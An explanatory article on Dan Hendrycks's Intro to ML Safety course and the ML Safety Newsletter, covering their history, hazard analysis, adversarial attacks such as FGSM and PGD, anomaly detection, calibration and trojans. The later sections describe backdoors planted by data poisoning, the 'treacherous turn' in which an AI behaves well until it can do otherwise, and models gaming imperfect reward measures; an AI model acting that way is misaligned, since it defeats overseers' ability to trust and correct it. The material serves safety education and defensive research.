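# The Intro to ML Safety course and the ML Safety Newsletter: what they taught, whom they reached and what they changed

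## Who made the course and the newsletter, and for whom

Intro to ML Safety is a free online course on how to make machine learning systems safe. In machine learning (ML), programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nearly all of today's AI is built this way. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, designed the course and recorded its lectures. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit he directs, released it in August 2022. Hendrycks started the ML Safety Newsletter, a digest of recent safety papers, in October 2021, and CAIS later took it over. He meant the course and the newsletter for people who worked in ML or were studying it.

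The course and the newsletter are field-building rather than research. Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill or influence of people in a research field. In the first issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, Hendrycks told readers that he was writing it as part of "a larger community building effort". Field-building is hard to judge because its results are what other people go on to do, and some of them would have done it anyway.

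### Hendrycks and CAIS

In 2021 Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley, supervised by Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. He had made his reputation in ordinary ML. In *ML Safety*, an abstract with a short biography, he wrote that he had helped contribute the GELU, an activation function (the formula that sets how strongly an artificial neuron responds to its input). He called it the most used activation function in leading models such as BERT and GPT. He also listed a baseline method for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and benchmarks for how well models cope when conditions change. He later classed those two topics as "monitoring" and "robustness", so when he asked ML researchers to take up safety, he was asking for work close to his own. The US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long interest in risks from advanced AI, both funded him.

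The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) came into public view during 2022, and teaching was among its first activities. In May, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022) invited undergraduates to a paid summer programme and credited its safety lectures to Hendrycks "at UC Berkeley". Three months later, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* (TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z, 2022) called the same material a CAIS project. TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z are the forum handles of Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang. By September, CAIS was describing the summer programme as its own. The group was small. Hendrycks thanked seven people for helping to design the course, including Woodside and Zhang. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* also thanks the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's regranting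 programme paid for the summer programme.

### Ways into the field in 2021

In 2021, a student curious about AI safety had to learn about it mostly by reading. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members had come to see AI as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently curtail humanity's future. The researcher Rohin Shah summarised new work in his regular Alignment Newsletter, which had passed its 160th issue. AGI Safety Fundamentals offered guided study in reading groups, with a curriculum by Richard Ngo.

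TW123 and colleagues called Ngo's course the best conceptual overview available and said it had given hundreds of people a better understanding of the subject. They also said that no one had yet offered a course on empirical safety research, meaning experiments on actual ML models, or one in the usual university format of lectures, readings and assignments. They thought most existing material assumed readers were unusually open to arguments about existential risk. Because they were launching a course, they had an interest in describing the gap as wide, but Shah, who ran the established digest, reported a similar need for help with research papers. In Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021), he welcomed Hendrycks's new newsletter because it covered papers that he wanted to know about, had no time to read and often found hard to put in context.

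There were openings for people further along. The same issue of Shah's digest advertised internships at CHAI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the next issue carried Open Philanthropy's call for proposals on deep learning and safety, offering a successful applicant up to $1 million over two years. An applicant for a grant of that size already needs a research idea. A competent ML student lacked a list of problems in familiar terms and somebody to teach the background.

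### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

In September 2021, before the course and the newsletter began, Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research problems that they called a new roadmap for the field. Hendrycks and Steinhardt were at Berkeley, Carlini was at Google and Schulman was at OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Steinhardt and Schulman also co-wrote, had already set out five practical research problems related to accidents in ML.

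In a summary for Shah's digest, Hendrycks wrote that the new paper was meant to make the case for safety to the broader ML research community, and that he wanted more than a third of that community to end up working on safety problems. This was an ambitious target for a subject whose main discussions, by his own account, had stayed inside a small circle of effective altruists. To suit ML researchers, the paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) and either left existential risk implicit or called it "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks and his co-author later explained in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion. If this was concealment, it was brief, since by 20 October 2021 Hendrycks had described in Shah's digest how each of the paper's problems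 bore on existential risk.

Hendrycks and colleagues defined ML safety as ML research that aims to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and risks from rare events. Because that definition alone would cover a lot of research, they narrowed it to cases where more capable systems can be expected to be less safe, or where the problem seemed likely to get harder within the decade.

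They then argued for starting work on safety now, without relying on any claims about superintelligent machines. Safety is easier to build in early, they said, citing a report for the US Department of Defense according to which about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in its development. They also pointed to the Internet, which began as an academic tool and which engineers have been patching ever since. Another reason to start early is that flaws in a solution can take time to find. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and stood for years before somebody found the error. Ordinary software engineering is of limited help, because an ML model's behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted in training, not on written rules that a programmer can correct line by line. They also argued that the market can't be relied on to make systems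 safe. Boeing, in a hurry to keep pace with competitors, took shortcuts on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes within five months.

This argument relies mostly on analogy. The 75% figure comes from conventional engineering, and nobody had shown that it carries over to neural networks. But the argument was meant to be one an engineer could accept at every step while thinking existential risk absurd. In the following sections, "ML-native framing" means presenting safety this way, as measurable problems inside ML research.

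The body of the paper gives a "motivation" for each problem and then "directions" for work on it. In discussing attacks on image classifiers, for instance, the paper noted that most researchers studied changes too small to matter to a human eye. It added that real attackers don't face this restriction, since malware only has to get past the detector, whatever it looks like. The paper therefore called for work on visible attacks and on attacks whose form the defender does not know beforehand, and these directions were specific enough for a doctoral student to start on right away.

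### The four research areas

The authors sorted the problems under four headings, and Hendrycks kept all four for the course.

- Robustness is a model's ability to go on working in unusual conditions or when somebody is trying to fool it: a self-driving car should stop at a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and drive past one on somebody's shirt.
- Monitoring covers the means by which people notice misuse, unreliable predictions and unexpected abilities in a model: if a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on 70% of such days, and the people relying on it need to know if it does not.
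- Alignment is the work of building models that represent human values, including those that are hard to spell out, and pursue them safely: a governor of Delhi, so the story goes, paid a bounty for dead cobras to be rid of the snakes, and people bred cobras to collect it.
- Systemic safety is the use of ML against dangers in the surroundings in which people build and run ML systems: a program that finds the hole in a company's software before a burglar does can keep a harmless model out of the wrong hands.

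These definitions follow the paper. Those in the course announcement differ, in one case by a good deal.

| Area | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | TW123 and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swans" (rare events with very large effects) | Acceptable behaviour in abnormal, unforeseen, high-impact or adversarial events |
| Monitoring | Detecting malicious use, watching predictions, discovering unexpected functions | Reducing exposure to hazards and identifying them before they grow |
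| Alignment | Models that represent and safely optimise human values that are hard to specify | Reducing the hazards that arise when models pursue the wrong goals |
| Systemic safety | Using ML on broader risks to how people handle ML systems, such as cyberattacks | Using AI to prepare the world for AI, for example through better decision making and safety culture |

The newer wording borrows terms from hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering that has its own section in the course. The change matters little for robustness but more for alignment. Under the paper's definition, a model that doesn't understand human wellbeing still has an alignment problem, whereas under the course's definition it has one only if it pursues a wrong goal. TW123 and colleagues acknowledged that definitions of alignment vary. The paper also moved toward the language of hazards. Its earlier abstract described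 alignment as "steering ML systems", while the 2022 version of *Unsolved problems in ML safety* (Hendrycks, 2022) described it as "reducing inherent model hazards". Systemic safety also changed its name. Hendrycks was still calling it "External Safety" in October 2021, in both Shah's digest and the first newsletter.

### From the paper to the course

Hendrycks, commenting on a forum as Dan H, recommended the paper, a roadmap for researchers, for its several dozen project ideas. But he said it was "dense for newcomers" and that he was finishing a course to expand on it. He had been working on the course for eight months when it was announced. TW123 and colleagues hoped it would become the default for ML researchers who wanted to do safety-relevant work, and for undergraduates about to start. They expected students to know some deep learning (ML with many-layered neural networks) already. Unlike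 the paper, the course was to discuss existential risk openly.

The main dates run as follows.

- September 2021: Hendrycks and colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.
- October 2021: Hendrycks sent out the first issue of the newsletter, at the latest by the 20th, when Shah recommended it.
- 20 June to 19 August 2022: undergraduates tried the course in the summer programme, on the dates given in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*.
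- 6 August 2022: TW123 and colleagues announced the public release, with two lectures still to come.
- Autumn 2022: CAIS ran an abridged, eight-week version of the summer programme, and took applications from participants until 21 September.
- 20 February to 21 April 2023: the spring programme ran, according to *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*. Applications had closed on 29 January, the deadline in the Center for AI Safety's *Skill up in ML for AI safety*.
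- 12 June to 14 August 2023: these are the dates of the summer programme in *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*, nine weeks on the calendar for an eight-week course.
- 12 March 2026: issue 19 of the newsletter came out, the latest on the LessWrong page of its current writer, Alice Blair, where the newest entry of any kind dates from 10 April 2026.

The ML Safety Newsletter has changed hands. Hendrycks opened the first issue with "I am writing", but by *MLSN #8* the same sentence named the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) as the writer. Blair now describes the newsletter as her own work, and CAIS carries the text of issue 19, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, on its website. The newsletter is easy to confuse with CAIS's separate *AI Safety Newsletter*, which covers AI news and policy for readers with no technical background and had reached issue 86 by late November 2026.

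Hendrycks (2021) previewed the paper for ML researchers in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. The post had pictures of foggy roads and of an ambulance in front of a green light, and it didn't mention existential risk. The course was meant for people outside the effective altruism community, but it and its summer and virtual programmes were announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong and effectivealtruism.org, whose readers were far more likely than the average ML researcher to have already met the arguments about existential risk. At least some of the course's first audience therefore came from inside that community, though CAIS also supplied a separate web page for advertising, so it presumably looked for students elsewhere too.

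## What the course taught about hazards, robustness and monitoring

Intro to ML Safety began with an introduction and a review of deep learning, followed by a unit on hazard analysis, the study of how accidents happen in engineered systems and how engineers prevent them. TW123 and colleagues said it was unclear how far AI safety resembles the safety of cars, planes or ordinary software. They still thought hazard analysis was a good place to start, because its general lessons had applied in many industries, and people in some of those, such as information security, also have to plan for powerful opponents.

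The unit's three lectures covered the components of risk, models of accidents, and rare and extreme events. A written assignment tested students on all three. CAIS later renamed the unit "Safety Engineering". A March 2026 copy of the syllabus in Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course* still lists only recordings and slides for these lectures, while the two lectures on robustness also have written notes.

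### The risk formula

The lecture on risk decomposition gave students a formula:

risk = vulnerability × hazard exposure × hazard

A hazard is a source of danger, and its term in the formula covers both how common it is and how much harm it can do. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more likely to be harmed by that contact. *Summary of ML Safety Course* uses flu as an example. It is a set of lecture notes that an engineer wrote for his own reference, and the course's creators did not endorse it. In the example, the hazard is how common and severe flu is, exposure is how often a person meets carriers, and old age or poor health adds to vulnerability.

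To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a factory floor has 40 spills a month, workers step in a quarter of them, and a tenth of those steps end in an injury. The factory can then expect 40 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1 injury a month. Warning signs that halve the number of spills people step in would reduce this to 0.5. Adding non-slip shoes that halve the chance of a fall would reduce it to 0.25, and also mending a leaking pipe that causes half the spills would reduce it to 0.125.

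The course assigned an area of safety research to each factor.

| Factor | Remedy on the factory floor | Research area that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Mending the pipe | Alignment |
| Exposure | Warning signs | Monitoring |
| Vulnerability | Non-slip shoes | Robustness |

Systemic safety, the fourth area, can act on all three factors. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which the last unit of the course drew on, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave the same scheme but called the equation "notional", explaining that the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. The factory calculation works because spills and falls can be counted. Nobody has comparable numbers for, say, the chance that a future AI system will deceive its operators, so for the course's main concerns the formula serves only as a checklist.

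Hendrycks and Mazeika also divided the product by "ability to cope", meaning the ability to recover after an accident. They wrote that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a strong AI system, which would make the risk limitless. The formula is a fair reminder that there would be no second chance, but taken literally it makes every existential risk infinite, however improbable, so it can't be used to rank them.

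Hendrycks and Mazeika measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines of reliability, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p). A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four, and each further nine makes failure ten times less likely. For most products, another nine eventually isn't worth the money. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that existential risks have no such point, because humanity could not recover from even one failure. If the chance of a final catastrophe were 1% a century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, and at 0.1% it would last 1,000. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which they acknowledged was simplistic.

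### An engineer's objections to the formula

The engineer who wrote the lecture notes also reviewed the course, in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. He worked in upstream oil and gas and had some experience of engineering safety, but had never worked in ML. He wrote the review about a month after the course came out, as part of Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers. Thomas Woodside, who had helped make parts of the course, commented on a draft, and the review includes his comments. The review is one person's reaction to an unfinished course, and the reviewer warned that some of his complaints might only show how a student could misread the material. But he knew the accident models from his own work, and he liked finding them in a course on AI.

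He would have preferred a formula with two factors, the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. He argued that this separates cause from effect, because preventive measures lower the probability and reactive measures lower the severity. He granted that the course's version contained the same distinction, only less explicitly. The review includes no reply from Woodside on this point, but the two versions are compatible. The three numbers in the factory example give the frequency of injuries, and one would still need to know how severe they were. Hendrycks's later textbook uses both versions. In its section *Risk Decomposition*, students first write the risk of a crash on icy roads as probability times severity. They then look for ways to reduce the hazard (grit), the exposure (driving only when necessary) and the vulnerability (seat belts).

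The reviewer's objection to the table of research areas is harder to dismiss. He took vulnerability to mean how badly people suffer when something goes wrong, and could not see how a model's robustness would change that. He also thought the course used "exposure" in two senses, since monitoring exposes hidden hazards, while the formula concerns people's exposure to hazards. Hendrycks answered the point about robustness in a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, where he spoke of reducing vulnerabilities "inside of models". In that sense, the model is what could be damaged, and the public is at risk only indirectly. The reviewer was right, however, that finding a hazard does not by itself reduce people's exposure to it, because someone must also act on the warning.

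He also complained that the unit never named the hazard that ML safety is supposed to deal with. He suggested that the hazard is a goal a model learns in training that resembles the intended goal but doesn't match it. His example was a simulated mouse trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner.

### Slices of cheese and bow ties

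The next lecture presented several models of how accidents happen. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a system can fail, score each for severity, probability and ease of detection, and deal with the failures with the worst scores first.

In the Swiss cheese model, every safety measure is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If three independent checks each miss 10% of a model's dangerous outputs, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if the checks share a blind spot, perhaps because the same team built all three from the same data, an output that gets past one may well get past the others, and the combined miss rate could stay close to one in ten. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare list this among the Swiss cheese model's limitations, since it ignores causes that weaken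 several defences at once. The model still appears in official advice. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggests several "independent and overlapping" layers of defence for general-purpose AI, though independence is the hard part to achieve.

The reviewer liked the idea of several imperfect barriers but doubted that all four research areas were barriers. He wrote that a better safety culture helps everywhere but doesn't stop any particular accident. Woodside answered that some systemic safety work does act as a barrier, such as work to prevent attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models.

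A bow tie diagram has an unwanted event at the knot. The left side shows the possible causes and the measures that stop them from leading to the event, and the right side shows its consequences and the measures that limit them. Hendrycks's textbook, in *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, connects this to the two-factor formula, since measures on the left lower the probability and measures on the right lower the severity. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an AI example in which the unwanted event is a model telling somebody how to make a bioweapon. Filtering the training data and testing the model before release go on the left, while checking who the customers are and censoring the model's output go on the right.

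The course's bow tie diagram put monitoring and detection on the right, among the recovery measures, and the reviewer thought this was a mistake. He pointed out that a wet-floor alarm prevents falls, by letting people walk round the puddle or mop it up, and doesn't soften them. Woodside replied that anomaly detection could recognise situations in which an AI system would be dangerous to use and then stop people from using it there. This is also prevention, so the reply supports the reviewer more than the diagram. An alarm that goes off when a model starts to misbehave is a recovery measure if the misbehaviour is the event at the centre of the diagram, but a preventive one if that event is a person getting hurt. The reviewer added that for an existential catastrophe the right-hand side would be empty, because nobody would be left to recover.

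### STAMP and accidents without a single cause

FMEA, Swiss cheese and bow ties all assume that a chain of events leads to an accident, but some accidents don't fit that pattern. The standard example, which MIT OpenCourseWare also uses, is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The likeliest explanation is that the sensors registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and the software took the signal for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, sensors and software all worked as specified, so checking each part for a failure would not have revealed the problem.

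Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, proposed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) in the early 2000s for cases like this. As *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains it, STAMP treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system that comes from how people, machines and surroundings interact. The analyst draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, which may include a regulator, a company's management, an operator and software, and asks what each can make the level below do and what information it gets back. An accident is then a failure of control, as when an operator gives a reasonable order based on a report that is an hour out of date.

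Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that if accidents have diffuse causes, it is a mistake to demand that every safety researcher show a direct link between a project and a particular disaster. They listed indirect causes that also deserve attention: how seriously a laboratory's staff take safety, what safety features cost, whether competition leads a team to cut corners, and whether operators have heard so many false alarms that they ignore a real one. The argument helps justify useful work that can't be tied to a specific disaster. It also makes it hard to rule anything out, because researchers can claim some diffuse benefit for almost any improvement to an ML system, and Hendrycks and Mazeika gave no way to measure that benefit.

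The reviewer accepted that STAMP captures what the older models miss, but he noticed that the course never used it again. He doubted that STAMP had much to offer ML yet, since there had been no large accidents to investigate. *From Silos to Systems* has since adapted STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson and a colleague derived from STAMP, to find hazards in AI product development before an accident happens. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI systems, and warns that people may take a passed STAMP analysis as proof that a system is safe.

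The unit's last lecture was about black swans, extreme events that nobody expected. They are more common where quantities have long-tailed distributions, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Multiplication can produce long tails. Suppose ten coin tosses each add 1 to a sum or subtract 1 from it. The highest possible result is 10. If each toss instead doubles or halves a starting amount of 1, the highest result is 1,024. Each maximum comes up about once in a thousand tries. Somebody who had watched a few dozen tries would have a good idea of what to expect from the first game but not from the second. The course treated existential risks as extreme cases of such tails, for which past experience is a bad guide.

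### Adversarial examples

The robustness unit separated attacks from rare events, as Hendrycks had done in his 2021 post. The lecture on attacks started from the adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed, within a fixed limit, so as to make a model as wrong as possible. In symbols, the attacker wants to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a photograph of a cat, y is the right answer, f is the model and δ is the change. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is and which training normally reduces. The attacker must keep the size of the change, ‖δ‖, within a limit, ε. Commonly, no pixel may change by more than ε, and if ε is small enough, people can't see the difference between the two pictures.

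Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. When the total is 2.5, it assigns a 92% probability to the image being a cat. An attacker then changes every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0005, but all 10,000 lower it by 5. The total is now −2.5, and the probability of a cat has dropped to 8%.

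The lecture covered two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does what the attacker in the example did. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

In a real neural network the best direction can change along the way, so one large step may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, the limit on δ makes this a constrained optimisation problem, and an attacker who only followed the gradient would exceed the limit. PGD therefore moves the picture back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes too far. Both attacks require access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access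 can prepare the picture on another model and try it on the target, because the same change often fools both.

The main defence in the lecture was adversarial training. For each batch of training pictures, the programmer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, finds the worst changes within the budget, and trains the model to give the right answers on the changed pictures. The model's weights, θ, are then the solution to a problem with two layers:

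minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, the attack has to run again at every step. A model that has learned to resist earlier adversarial examples has different weak points, which an attacker will target. Rerunning the attack slows training, and the method protects only against the kind of change the programmer anticipated, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for work on unforeseen kinds of attack. According to the lecture notes, robustness also improves only slowly as the dataset grows. The lecture then covered certified robustness, in which the defender proves mathematically that the model's answer stays the same for every input within a certain distance of a given one, so the guarantee also covers new attacks that stay within that distance.

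TW123 and colleagues taught adversarial robustness partly because reward models need it. Many AI systems learn from a reward model, a second model that scores what they do. Training pushes the system towards whatever gets a high score, so if the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to some bad behaviour, training will tend to find that behaviour, much as an attacker would, even though nobody intends harm. A robust reward model still gives sensible scores under this pressure.

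Students had a written assignment on the unit and a programming assignment in which they implemented several of the methods themselves.

The reviewer thought that too much of the unit was about image classifiers. He was not convinced, "to strawman the course", that rotating pictures to improve a classifier would help to align a future general AI. Woodside agreed, but said such techniques could give insight into what robustness in general would require. The formula for an adversarial example is not specific to images, and the course did include attacks on text. However, the attacks, the training and the certificates all depend on the budget ε, which has no obvious equivalent in language because one can make a pixel 1% brighter but cannot change a word by 1%. A student who had finished the programming assignment would have understood the logic of attack and defence, but would have had to work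 out much of the rest anew for a chatbot.

### Robustness to rare events

An attacker creates an adversarial example by searching for the input near a given one that the model handles worst. The lecture on black swan robustness deals with inputs that come from a different distribution from the training data and may be far from anything in it. A snowstorm, for example, may produce images unlike any that a self-driving car's model was trained on. Training the model against tiny, carefully chosen changes to pixels doesn't necessarily help it handle snow.

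The lecture covered several sets of test data for image models. ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renderings of familiar objects, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions and places. The lecture also covered a language dataset, Adversarial NLI, which contains questions about whether one sentence follows from another, written by people to trip up models. These datasets are mainly used for testing, although the lecture notes describe them as training material. The Center for AI Safety itself spoke of benchmarks for measuring how well models cope with a shift in the data.

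One remedy was data augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its pictures. PixMix, for example, blends training pictures with intricate patterns such as fractals. According to the lecture notes, it improved results on corrupted pictures, adversarial attacks, consistency, calibration and anomaly detection all at once. The lecture also taught that larger models tend to perform better on unfamiliar data.

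The reviewer saw no real difference between the two robustness lectures, since both seemed to be about training on altered data. He also objected that nothing in the second was especially extreme. The review includes no answer to either complaint. The distinction between protecting against an opponent and protecting against bad luck is sound, and engineers in other fields rely on it. A lock, unlike a roof, has to withstand somebody who studies it. But his complaint about severity is a good one. The hazard unit had defined a black swan by its enormous consequences, while the benchmarks tested models on unusual inputs without such consequences, such as a blurred photograph of a dog.

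### Anomaly detection

If a model might fail on unusual inputs, someone should at least know when it receives one. Hendrycks and Mazeika used anomaly detection to show how ideas from hazard analysis apply to an ML problem. A detector reduces exposure by warning operators early, adds another layer of defense in the Swiss cheese model, and can trigger a fail-safe, such as handing control to a person.

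The course's simplest method was the baseline for detecting anomalies that Hendrycks had listed among his achievements in 2021. It takes the highest probability a classifier gives to any answer, called the maximum softmax probability, and treats a low value as a sign of an anomaly. A classifier first gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a model that knows only cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the logits 4, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 94%, 5% and 2%. For a picture of a toaster, the logits might be 1.2, 1 and 0.8, which makes the highest probability only about 40%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing in 2017 that classifiers tend to give lower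 maximum probabilities on anomalous inputs.

The method needs no extra computation, because any classifier already computes the probabilities, but the largest probability can be low even for an ordinary picture. A model with a thousand classes may give a photograph of a husky 50% for "husky" and 50% for "malamute", another sledge dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, described this as a dilution of probability among many similar classes. They proposed using the largest logit instead, which stays high when two answers both fit well. On average, it beat the older method for models trained on two large image collections.

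Students learned to compare detectors using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An operator chooses a threshold, and any input with an anomaly score above it sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs that set off the alarm, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. For example, if two anomalies score 0.6 and 0.3, and three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

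A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. For example, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and gives a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs has an AUROC of about 0.99, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are anomalies, the operator gets 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, and will soon ignore them all. The course also taught a measure that addresses this problem more directly, the rate of false alarms at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. Dietterich (2021) judged this kind of measure the most relevant to AI safety.

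Another technique, outlier exposure, trains the detector on examples of anomalies. Researchers commonly test a detector by treating one collection of pictures as normal and another as anomalous. The reviewer objected that this assumes one knows what the anomalies look like, and he doubted that the line between normal and anomalous would stay clear for more general systems. Woodside replied that a detector trained on one set of outliers can also detect others outside that set, which answers the first objection. Dietterich's work gives some support to the second. He noted that telling two collections apart is usually easier than recognising a new category within one, because whole collections differ in their general image statistics. A detector may do well on the test by noticing that the pictures come from a different source. The reviewer also asked how a technique in which the model guesses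 how somebody has rotated a picture would work for anything other than images, but no answer was printed.

One of the unit's two programming assignments was on anomaly detection.

### Calibration

The lecture on interpretable uncertainty was about knowing when to rely on a model. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record. To measure the error, one sorts the predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. On 50 of them it is 90% confident and gets 40 right, which is 80%. On the other 50 it is 60% confident and gets 30 right, which is exactly 60%. The gaps are 0.1 and 0. The root-mean-square calibration error weights the square of each gap by the group's share of the predictions, adds them up and takes the square root:

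√(0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0²) ≈ 0.07

The model's confidence is therefore off by about seven percentage points, and the fault lies in the predictions about which it was most confident.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. So the course also taught the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, and one who is always certain and always right scores 0.

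One simple way to improve calibration is to average the predictions of several models. Another is temperature tuning, which divides all the logits by a single number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the cat photograph's logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the model's confidence falls from 94% to 74%.

The reviewer wondered what this had to do with safety, because he thought better forecasts made a model more powerful. The review contains no reply, but the temperature example partly answers him. Dividing the logits by 2 leaves "cat" in first place, so the model gets exactly as many answers right as before, and people can better judge when to check its work. His objection is stronger when the model's purpose is to produce probabilities, as in weather forecasting or finance. The course's final unit covered the wider question of safety work that also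 makes AI more capable.

### Looking inside models

The rest of the monitoring unit covered what a model does internally or might do in future. In the transparency lecture, students learned about saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that contributed most to the model's answer. The reviewer quoted with approval the lecture's warning that many such tools "create fun-to-look-at visualizations" but reveal little about how the model reaches its predictions.

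A trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then it does what the attacker intended. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, since the testers do not know the trigger. One detection method the course taught is to search for the trigger. If the defender knows roughly what form it takes, a program can look for a pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer whatever else is in the picture. The defender can then remove the parts of the network that respond to the pattern. According to the lecture, recent work had found trojans harder to detect than people expected. Students worked on the problem in the unit's other programming assignment.

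Woodside and colleagues were interested in trojans mainly because the research might produce ways to detect a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. The reviewer questioned the connection, citing an account in which a deceptive system must have a goal that persists when its weights change, understand that training is selecting it for certain behaviour, and expect the threat of modification to end one day. Planting a trojan by poisoning data requires none of this. Woodside answered that a trojan also makes a model do a particular thing in a very specific situation, which is "perhaps similar" to a treacherous turn, and that learning to detect one might help detect the other. Trojans are useful for testing detectors because a researcher who has planted one can check whether a detector finds it. However, a detector that relies on knowing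 the form of the trigger would lack its main clue if nobody had planted the behaviour.

The last lecture of the unit was about behaviour that nobody programmed. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow or as training continues. A model may also start proxy gaming, which means scoring well on an imperfect measure without doing what the measure was supposed to capture. The course suggested comparing a model's behaviour with that of a trusted model and treating a large difference as a warning. The reviewer found the idea of such a detector strange. He argued that a model that games its measure is doing exactly what its programmers told it to do, so the detector would only measure how well they had specified the goal. Woodside gave him an example of when that would be useful. Asking a large group of people what they think is slow and expensive, so programmers train the model on a cheaper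 substitute. A detector could help a lot if it showed when the substitute had drifted away from what people would say, without anyone having to ask them each time.

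## What the course taught about alignment, systemic safety and existential risk

The second half of the course had less research to draw on than the first. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks called alignment a more "inchoate" area than robustness or monitoring and guessed that there were about ten papers on honesty. In a rough table of priorities, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave all their alignment problems the top rating for both importance and neglectedness, and gave adversarial robustness the lowest rating for neglectedness. At launch, the alignment unit had lectures on honest models and machine ethics. TW123 and colleagues postponed a third lecture, on power aversion, until the autumn because there was so little experimental work to teach.

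### What counted as alignment

TW123 and colleagues defined alignment as reducing the hazards inherent in a model, which arise when it pursues the wrong goals "explicitly or operationally". "Operationally" covers a system whose stated goal is right but which does something else in practice. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared this to a company that gives each department its own targets, and then some departments gain power and pull the company away from its original purpose. An AI system that splits a long task into smaller ones could go wrong in the same way.

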